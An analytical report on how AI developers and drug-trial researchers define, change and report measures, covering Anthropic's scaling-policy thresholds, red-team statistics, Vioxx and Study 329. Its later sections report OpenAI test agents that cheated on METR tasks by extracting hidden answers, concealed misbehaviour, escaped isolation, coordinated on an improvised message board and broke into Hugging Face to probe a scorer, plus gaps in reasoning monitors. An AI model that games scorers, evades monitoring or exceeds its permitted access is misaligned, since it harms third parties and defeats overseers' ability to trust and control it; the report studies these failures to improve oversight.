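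Crossing the threshold can also require an external review, but the wording leaves a gap. The review is required when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met but held that its newest model had not met it. Under a literal reading, Anthropic could be past the threshold without having any model that triggers the review. Its commitment to delay when in the lead uses the same term but also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Defining the trigger as any determination that the threshold has been met would close the gap.

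Anthropic has been more transparent about changes to its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old wording and dates of goals it has completed or changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of being at least as good, by January 2027, at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It declared the goal complete on 6 October. Anthropic had specified the comparison in advance but not how to weigh one serious finding against several minor ones, which left it some room to decide what counted as success.

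On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He presented this as a voluntary step to meet a higher standard, not a response to an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also called for laws requiring independent testing, evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and limits on AI systems improving their successors. Under the proposed laws, regulators could block models whose risks they found unacceptable. This would move the final judgement outside the company, which none of Anthropic's own amendments has done.

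### Rewriting a threshold as models approach it

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it still published a report on sabotage risk. It said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like.

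Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The later version 3.4 has no separate threshold for entry-level research. Version 3.0 also ended Anthropic's promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It had also found fixed lists of required controls too rigid for future models.

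Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewritten policy, anticipates anger about the move away from hard commitments. It points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose objections appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the rewrite an abandonment of the commitment to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a middle position. It welcomes the new reports, although they rely largely on self-reporting, and favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company will not keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their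 own commitments.

Anthropic then changed the definition of the acceleration threshold twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified progress. It called this a clarification, but the productivity reading would probably have put Anthropic over the threshold much sooner, because employees' self-reported productivity gains were already well above a factor of 2 a few months before METR's investigation.

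The July change dealt with a subtler case, in which AI research tools keep progress constant when it would otherwise have slowed to half its former pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but there is no visible acceleration. Under version 3.4 this does not count, because Anthropic would expect such a trend to continue rather than speed up. This fits the threshold's purpose of catching the start of runaway improvement. Version 3.4 also replaces the dated baseline with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe.

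Both clarifications made the threshold harder to meet, and the second took effect a week before the date on which METR thinks models may have met it. A change with this timing would look suspicious in a clinical trial. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, which counts against the suspicion that it changed the threshold to avoid meeting it. But by then, meeting the threshold had less serious consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy.

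Readers can trace this sequence in the public record because Anthropic keeps earlier versions, gives reasons for changes and publishes marked-up changes for most minor revisions. Unlike a company that must restate its earlier profits, Anthropic does not have to apply the new wording to past models. It would help to judge each new model under both the old and new definitions in the first report after a change, so that readers could see whether the amendment altered the verdict.

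### An index rated by the company's own models

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Calvin included the 26% in his list of criticisms, so the figure is already used in arguments about whether the company is moving too fast.

"Leads" is a defined level on Anthropic's scale of automation, at which people still supervise the work. But a percentage of work also needs a unit. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 tasks in a month. Claude leads 26 that would each take a person an hour, and people lead 74 that take ten hours each. Claude's share is 26% of tasks but only 3.4% of working hours (26 / 766). Splitting one of Claude's tasks into five would raise its share of tasks without adding any work. Weighting by computing power or importance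 would give other percentages.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings may be lenient. The Claude auditor that rejected Claude's runs least often may have been lenient too. A newer rating model could also apply the scale differently, which could explain part of the rise. Anthropic could check for these problems by having one fixed version rate both months' work, and by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

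Only someone with the rating instructions, the exact model version and Anthropic's internal records of the work could recompute the index. METR's investigation shows that an outside body can get such access if the company invites it.

The index also cannot replace the acceleration threshold. If research steps were done one after another and Claude completed its 26% instantly, the research would finish only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller, if people must wait for experiments to run. An overseer therefore needs both figures and a definition of each.

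### What zero failures can prove

Companies also test whether a model will help with dangerous requests. In *red-teaming*, testers try to provoke harmful answers, and the company reports how often they succeed. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Kaur works out how strong a claim such a test can support when the testers provoke no harmful answers.

If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the tests are independent, the probability of no harmful answers in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this probability equals 5%:

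p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a model passes all 520 tests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the model gives harmful answers to less than 0.57% of requests of that kind, or about one in 174 (1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%). The true rate could still be above zero.

Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 tests, but one with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance. To keep the chance of a mistaken pass below 5%, testers need 299 requests for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Kaur concludes that no feasible set of fixed requests is large enough for the rarest catastrophic harms, and that companies must rely on other evidence for these. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can learn more from each attempt, but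 a hundred connected attempts count as one trial.

By the same formula, if the agent detects all four planted requests in the weekly report, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53%.

Similar requests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 520 requests come in groups of ten variations on a theme, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides 520 by 1.9, leaving the equivalent of about 274 independent requests. The failure rate also depends on whether requests or answers are counted. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, gave four failures among 328 requests, but the testers had sampled five answers to each. The share of harmful answers could have been anywhere from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to nearly 20 in 1,640 (1.2%). In nine public reports by AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both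 an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

Kaur proposes that companies register the categories of harm, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. But a company could meet that deadline and still set its criteria after seeing the test results, so registration needs to come before the first test.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why the decision criteria matter. Anthropic reports that a version of the model trained only to be helpful scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. It classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both doubts are reasonable, but the simulated targets were part of the test's design, so Anthropic could have stated beforehand that a high score would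 be inconclusive, or what further test it would run.

Kaur's numbers depend on assumed rates of harm, and the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. AdvBench and a similar benchmark differed measurably from a sample of real users' questions, though that sample did not represent determined attackers. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would invalidate the calculation.

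### Evaluation Cards and the missing date

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for reporting tests of AI systems in *Evaluation Cards*. They reviewed 52 papers and grouped the recommendations by stage. The design stage includes pre-registration of how the test was developed and designed. A second stage, before the test runs, covers the protocol, scoring rules, data held back for the final test, pilot runs and checks for contamination (test questions that a model may have seen in training).

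The cards themselves contain less, because Reuel and colleagues build them automatically from published material and include only items likely to appear there. They leave commitments made before a run to separate registries, which a card can link to. They chose this design because developers have rarely adopted formats that require filling in long new forms. Developers may also leave fields empty.

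The cards can at least show gaps in reporting. Across 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce their results. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In about half of the groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

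A complete card would show which metric a developer reported and how to rerun the test, but not whether the developer chose that metric before seeing the scores. To show that, the card would have to make the link to a registry compulsory, print the registration date next to the result, and mark an empty field as "not registered".

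## Harms that no one listed: adverse events in drug trials

A registry can only hold measures that somebody thought of, and a new drug may harm patients in a way that nobody expected. Researchers running drug trials therefore fix a few benefit outcomes in advance but record harms of every kind as they come up.

An *adverse event* is any unfavourable medical event in a trial participant. Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials*, distinguish it from an *adverse reaction*, which presumes that the treatment was the cause. Recording every event before judging its cause prevents a doctor from leaving out a heart attack because the patient smoked. Researchers who already suspect a particular harm, perhaps because a similar drug causes it, can also name it in the protocol as an *event of special interest* and follow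 it more closely.

### From a patient's words to a table

At each visit, a nurse or doctor asks an open question, such as how the patient has been since last time, and writes the answer on a case report form. A coder then matches the answer to a term in a standard dictionary, so that "threw up" and "was sick" count as the same harm.

Most drug companies code adverse events with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which has five levels. The coder picks the closest of tens of thousands of entries at the lowest level. Each entry belongs to one *preferred term*, the level at which reports usually count events. Preferred terms belong to broader groups and finally to 27 classes, most of them organ systems. A statistician counts the patients with each preferred term in each treatment group. The full list can run to many pages, so published tables often show only the terms above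 a cut-off, such as 5% of patients in either group.

Suppose a new drug sometimes makes blood pressure drop when patients stand up. The trial has 200 patients in each group, and no patient has more than one of the events below. The numbers are invented.

| On the case report form | Preferred term | MedDRA class | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Room spun when I got up" | Vertigo | Ear | 4 | 1 |
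| "Blacked out in the shower" | Syncope | Nervous system | 3 | 0 |
| "Fell getting out of bed" | Fall | Injury | 3 | 1 |
| "Pressure low on standing" | Orthostatic hypotension | Vascular | 2 | 1 |
| All four | | | 12 (6%) | 3 (1.5%) |

A term must be recorded for ten patients to reach the 5% cut-off, so the published table would include none of these terms. Even in the full list they would be pages apart, because each belongs to a different class. Counted together, they meet the cut-off, and a difference that large has a p-value of about 0.03.

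Grouping too broadly can hide the same harm. If 132 patients on the drug and 123 on placebo had an adverse event of any kind, chance could easily explain the difference. Someone who knows which patients took the drug can therefore make a harm appear or disappear by choosing how broadly to group adverse events. MedDRA includes lists of related terms, called standardised queries, so a company can commit in advance to a grouping that somebody else drew up.

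### Suicidal behaviour under a milder name

Coding can also change how serious a harm sounds. Study 329, sponsored by the company that is now GSK, compared the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with the older drug imipramine and a placebo. It followed 275 adolescents with major depression for eight weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* The 2001 paper on the trial implied that paroxetine was safe and effective.

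Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* and disagreed on both points. Jon Jureidini, one of the reanalysts, told Time that the original paper had put suicide attempts serious enough to need hospital treatment under "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods. (The original authors had also switched outcomes on the benefit side, reporting a modified version of one planned outcome and four that the plan had not listed as primary.)

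A reader who saw "emotional lability" in a table would have had little reason to think of suicide, and could not have corrected the label from the table. The label doesn't prove that anyone meant to conceal the attempts, since a coder may choose a vague term in good faith if the dictionary or the form suggests it.

*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that the reanalysts had access to the case report forms of 34% of the participants, or about 94 people, and used the descriptions in them to reclassify events. They could not check the forms for the other participants. Recoding also lets the new coder choose between terms, and a trial's critics may prefer the more serious term just as its sponsor may prefer the milder one. Coders who do not know which treatment each patient received cannot favour either side in this way.

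Going back to the original description of an event helps only if it contains enough detail. *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments* sorted event descriptions from trials of drugs for the disorder into standard categories. A comment that a patient had taken nine capsules in one day was enough to classify the event as self-injury of unknown intent. Another record contained only "Injury (trauma)", so it went into the category for events with too little information.

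GSK responded to the reanalysis by saying that the higher risk of suicidality in young patients was already widely known, and that the drug's label had carried clear warnings for more than a decade. So regulators had acted without waiting for a correction to the paper. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal added an expression of concern only on 30 September 2025, after a critic had sued, and that other publications had cited the paper 451 times by then.

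### Two closing dates in one trial

In January 1999 the drug company Merck began VIGOR, a trial comparing its painkiller rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx) with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that rofecoxib caused less stomach damage, and patients taking it did have about half as many stomach and upper-gut events.

They also had more heart attacks. Heart trouble was not wholly unforeseen, because Merck already had a panel of independent experts who classified heart events without knowing the treatment, as a lawyer for the company wrote in a response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007). But the trial had no agreed plan for analysing these events. NPR's *Timeline* (2007) traces how it acquired one:

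| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1999 | The trial's safety board learns that 79 patients on rofecoxib and 41 on naproxen have had serious heart problems or died |
| December 1999 | The board asks Merck for a plan to analyse heart events before the trial ends |
| January 2000 | Merck prefers to wait and combine the results with those of other trials; the board's chair presses for an immediate analysis |
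| February 2000 | Merck and the chair agree to count heart events reported by 10 February, at least a month before the last patient finishes |
| March 2000 | Merck receives the trial results |
| May 2000 | The authors submit their paper to the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
| July 2000 | An internal Merck memo refers to three further heart attacks, all on rofecoxib |
| October 2000 | Merck tells the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about them |
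| November 2000 | The journal publishes the paper without them |

The journal's editors learned of the three heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA made the data public, but assumed the attacks had happened too late to be included in the paper. The editors changed their minds after lawyers suing Merck obtained the July memo. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) then published an *Expression of Concern*, which gave the figures with and without the missing events. A relative risk above 1 means more heart attacks on rofecoxib.

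| | Counted to 10 February 2000 | Including the three later heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks, rofecoxib against naproxen | 17 against 4 | 20 against 4 |
| Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Among patients with no medical reason to take aspirin | 9 against 4 | 12 against 4 |
| Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

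The authors refused to issue a correction, because the heart attacks had occurred after a prespecified cut-off date. One of them, Thomas Schnitzer, defended this in an interview in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). Researchers decide when to stop counting before they start, he argued, and "you don't change the rules later". He added that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same. The editors replied that somebody had apparently chosen the date shortly before the trial ended, and that stomach events had counted for a month longer. (Schnitzer put the gap at about two weeks.)

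Schnitzer has a point about the size of the risk. The patient-year figures in the expression of concern give a rate of about 7.3 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years on rofecoxib before the cut-off and 7.8 after it. The early cut-off excluded about a seventh of the follow-up and a similar share of the heart attacks. It had a larger effect on the results for patients with no medical reason to take aspirin. The paper had concluded that the extra risk differed between these patients and the few who did have such a reason. After adding the three missing heart attacks, the editors called this conclusion misleading.

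The claim that the date was set in advance is weaker. The date was set before Merck received the results, but 13 months after the trial began and three months after the safety board had seen the excess. The board's chair, who knew about the excess, helped choose the date. He may have wanted a quick analysis, which would also explain an early date. But most of the data already existed, so agreeing on the date beforehand does not rule out selection.

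Even if the cut-off date had been fixed in January 1999, that would not have justified leaving the later cases out of the paper. A cut-off determines which events enter the planned analysis, and the authors could have reported the others in a separate sentence. At least two authors knew about the three heart attacks before submitting the first of two revisions. Merck's lawyer pointed out that the company presented the later data at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, but this helped regulators and specialists, not doctors who had read only the journal.

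The wording of the trial paper probably misled readers more than the missing cases did. Berman (2021) notes in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the paper gave the stomach results as the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but the heart attack results as the risk on naproxen relative to rofecoxib. It described heart attacks as "less common in the naproxen group", at 0.1% against 0.4%, with a relative risk of 0.2. It suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, although no placebo-controlled trial had shown this. Readers had to invert the 0.2 to see that the risk on rofecoxib was five times as high, and few readers do that calculation.

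Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after another trial showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. By then an estimated 20 million Americans had taken it.

### What reporting guidelines require

In 2001 the CONSORT checklist for trial papers had a single item on harms. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* recounts that its authors added an extension on harms in 2004 because evidence was accumulating that trial papers covered harms poorly. The 2022 version, CONSORT Harms, asks authors to define their planned outcomes completely, for harms as well as benefits, including how and when they assessed them. Under item 6c, authors must also describe whether and how they identified outcomes they had not specified in advance, and any criteria they used to select them. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) have since updated the general guideline in *CONSORT 2025 statement*.

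Item 6c would have applied to the VIGOR paper, which did not explain how its authors chose the heart events they counted. But the item applies only where relevant, and *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*, which checked eight trials against the 2022 list, marked it "not applicable" for all of them. A paper could get that mark because it had no unplanned harms to report or because its authors never looked for any. Requiring a sentence such as "we asked an open question at every visit and found nothing outside the planned list" would distinguish the two cases.

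Authors often neglect the planned part too. Only three of the eight trials defined their outcomes adequately, and the median trial met half of the recommendations. In *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, 14 of 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery defined their outcomes adequately.

### When an open entry becomes a fixed field

The two cases suggest how to design a report template that allows for unexpected harms. It needs fixed fields for expected harms and an open field for everything else, which the reporter must fill in, if only with "none". The reporter must also keep every original description, because Study 329's reanalysts could not have reclassified anything from the coded terms alone. The template also needs a rule for moving a recurring harm out of the open field, so that nobody has to negotiate how to count it after seeing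 the numbers, as Merck and the safety board did.

For a trial, the rule could work like this:

1. Every month, two coders who do not know the treatments read the new descriptions and group those that might describe the same harm.
2. The safety board counts the patients in each group by treatment.
3. If the split between treatments is so uneven that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time, that harm becomes a fixed field.
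4. The new field takes over the settings of the existing ones, including the closing date, the direction of the comparison and the use of counts as well as percentages.
5. The final report gives the events from before and after the change separately, as well as the total.

The last step is necessary because the early events triggered the rule, so the later ones are a fairer test. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug still needs the total number of events.

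VIGOR's safety board would have triggered this rule at its November 1999 meeting. If the two drugs were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 79 against 41 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand trials. According to the minutes, the board found the trend "disconcerting" but the numbers small. From then on, the rule would have required the same closing date for heart events as for stomach events, and the paper would have had to report the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen for both.

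The 1% limit can miss real harms and still raise false alarms. With treatment groups of equal size, a harm that affects seven patients on the drug and none on placebo does not meet the limit, because chance produces a split that uneven about 1.6% of the time. The invented blood-pressure drug, with 12 patients against 3, would not meet it either. A 5% limit would catch both. But if the coders form 40 independent groups of harmless events, each with the full 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, compared with 33% at the 1% limit. Monthly checks raise both figures. Event groups with few cases have a lower chance of a false alarm, because few splits are possible.

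The looser limit may be reasonable if a false alarm only adds a row to the next report. Stopping a trial or withdrawing a drug needs stronger evidence. For rare but serious harms, such as liver failure, even 5% is too strict, and the protocol can specify that a single case is enough to create a field.

A numerical alarm also depends on the quality of the reports it uses. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* applied one to the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, which collects reports on drugs already in use. The alarm sounds when a drug and an event are reported together much more often than expected, with the lower end of a 90% interval for the ratio of observed to expected reports above 2. For rofecoxib and heart attacks, this happened in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. *Early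 Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious reactions. They are especially likely to miss common events such as heart attacks, which many people have without taking the drug. A trial has an advantage because staff ask every patient about adverse events and can compare the answers with those of a second group.

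Open fields also bring back some of the choice that fixed definitions remove. VIGOR alone offers several true ratios for harm to the heart. The safety board's count in November 1999 was 1.9 times as high on rofecoxib as on naproxen. In data that Merck gave the FDA, the risk of a cardiovascular event was 2.37 times as high, and the risk of a heart attack was 4.25 or 5.00 times as high, depending on the closing date. Before promotion, a company could quote the lowest ratio and a lawyer for injured patients the highest. The rule ends this only if the board defines a heart event when it creates the field, and the coders' grouping still depends on judgement.

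Overreacting to an alarm can also do harm. Maarten Boers, a rheumatologist who had advised two other drug companies, argued in another response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* that the evidence on heart attacks had not been strong enough to justify withdrawing rofecoxib. He wrote that for most patients, the risk of an ulcer, bleed or perforation from such painkillers far exceeded the risk to the heart. A report that moves a new harm into its own field should therefore show it beside the benefit, with the number of patients affected by each.

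## Two AI failures the rules did not foresee: cheating in METR's tests and the Hugging Face breach

Like drug researchers, people who test AI systems come across behaviour that their reports were not designed to include. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a score for a new OpenAI model because the model cheated so often and the rules for the metric did not fully cover cheating. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was the behaviour that mattered most, and OpenAI had no metric for it.

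### How METR fits a time horizon

A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also by METR, explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours.

The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model attempts each one about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

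p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a family of similar ones, so that 16 related tasks count as much as four separate ones. It calculates the confidence interval by redrawing families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time.

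With h = 10 hours and β = 0.6, for instance, a model would succeed on 50% of ten-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of hundred-hour tasks. On such a shallow curve, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the model succeeded on 60% of ten-hour tasks and β stayed the same, h would rise to almost 20 hours.

Long tasks are also scarce. When METR (2026) introduced the current set in January, 31 of its tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above that length.

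### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

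| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at ten-hour tasks, with three honest successes, two honest failures and five runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. With β at 0.6, the horizons are about 2.4, 20 and 101 hours. In this invented example, one entry under "exclusions" can change the result about fortyfold.

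All three ways of scoring a cheating run have a flaw. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding it removes the most evidence on the tasks where the model cheats most, and for GPT-5.6 Sol this left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

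METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

The evidence suggests that METR chose its main scoring rule before seeing the three figures, which would look suspicious if it had chosen the rule afterwards. METR calls counting cheating as failure its "standard methodology", and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also describes this as METR's normal practice. METR's methodology page, whose latest logged update is from May, explains that software and people flag suspicious runs and that several reviewers then settle the scores, but it does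 not state what score a confirmed cheat receives. An AI-generated news item by Smith, which is a weak source, reports that an earlier result for GPT-5.4, about 5.7 hours, already counted cheating as failure.

METR very probably had a rule for cheating in an individual run, but it had no published rule for cases where cheating is so common that the result depends on how it is counted. A less careful evaluator could have applied the existing rule and reported 11.3 hours without comment, and a company seeking investors could have quoted 270 hours.

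### Correcting the formula in March

METR had already changed the metric once that year. Until 3 March, its program penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. METR (2026) explained in a note on 20 March that removing the penalty had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

METR handled this much as a company restates its accounts. It recalculated the figures for both old and new models and recorded the date in a public log. The methodology page also keeps the original 2025 version of the metric beside the current one. The log entry is a single line, so for 17 days readers could learn from the log that the figures had changed, but not the details.

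The March note covers debatable choices as well as the error. METR tested several other ways of fitting the data, and most of them would lower recent horizons further. Different curves, for example, would cut the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. METR kept its main method but published these alternatives, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

METR's method can give a model a shorter time horizon for better results. When METR altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task length.

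A curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen families of tasks. METR would therefore have a good reason to adopt it, although the note's figures imply that this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon to a little over eight hours. METR could announce the new curve in an amendment before it tests the next model, and report results under both the old and new curves for a while.

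### What OpenAI measured, and what it missed

METR's June post also discussed incidents OpenAI had told it about, in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved and concealed it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. On the day METR published the post, agents in an OpenAI evaluation gained administrator access to one of the company's internal services.

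The evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and about 5% of the agents were running GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

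OpenAI had systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these systems covered many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI could have truthfully reported that it monitored most internal use of coding agents without disclosing that its riskiest tests were unmonitored. A coverage field listing every kind of run, monitored or not, would have shown the omission.

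People nevertheless noticed parts of the problem several times. The next table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
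| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
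| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and disclosed its involvement the next day |

Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI did, although OpenAI staff had seen warning signs earlier. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company found the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

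OpenAI's accounts describe alerts and investigations, but not what routine dashboards or summaries showed managers during those weeks. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's safeguards or its response, which were outside the agreed scope. The public record therefore does not show whether a regular report looked reassuring while the problem grew.

OpenAI has since required that models' written reasoning be monitored whenever it trains or evaluates models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A severe alert now pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also created a test of how readily a model tampers with surrounding systems during ExploitGym.

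OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, it also used what it learned from reviewing the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Their success on the events of July may therefore be weak evidence of how well they would detect a different failure.

### Goodhart's law and the scorer

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A high ExploitGym score is meant to reflect skill at finding weaknesses in software. An agent rewarded for the score may look for any way to raise it, including ways that don't require this skill.

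To pass a task, an agent must capture a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible by mistake, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the benchmark's public paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended method, and they expected this check to disqualify them.

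OpenAI had not implemented that check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI considers the search for solutions a more important motive than they do, though it too describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag. OpenAI says none of this improved the agents' scores.

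Keeping the real scorer secret did not protect OpenAI, because the agents' uncertainty about the scorer gave them a reason to investigate it. If they had known that a flag was enough, they might have submitted their flags and stopped. OpenAI would then have avoided the breach but received inflated scores, which it might have mistaken for skill.

Any commitment that the reporter can read has this problem. The agent in the weekly report could improve its rate by adding harmless actions, and a more capable agent might find less obvious methods. Choosing definitions after the fact would be worse, since the agent could then pick the flattering figure without changing its behaviour. The overseer can instead fix some measures in advance without showing them to the reporter.

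For a *held-out measure*, the overseer writes the definition, leaves a dated copy with a custodian and calculates the figure from data that the reporter cannot see. METR can check its results in a similar way because about 85% of its tasks are private. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% time horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

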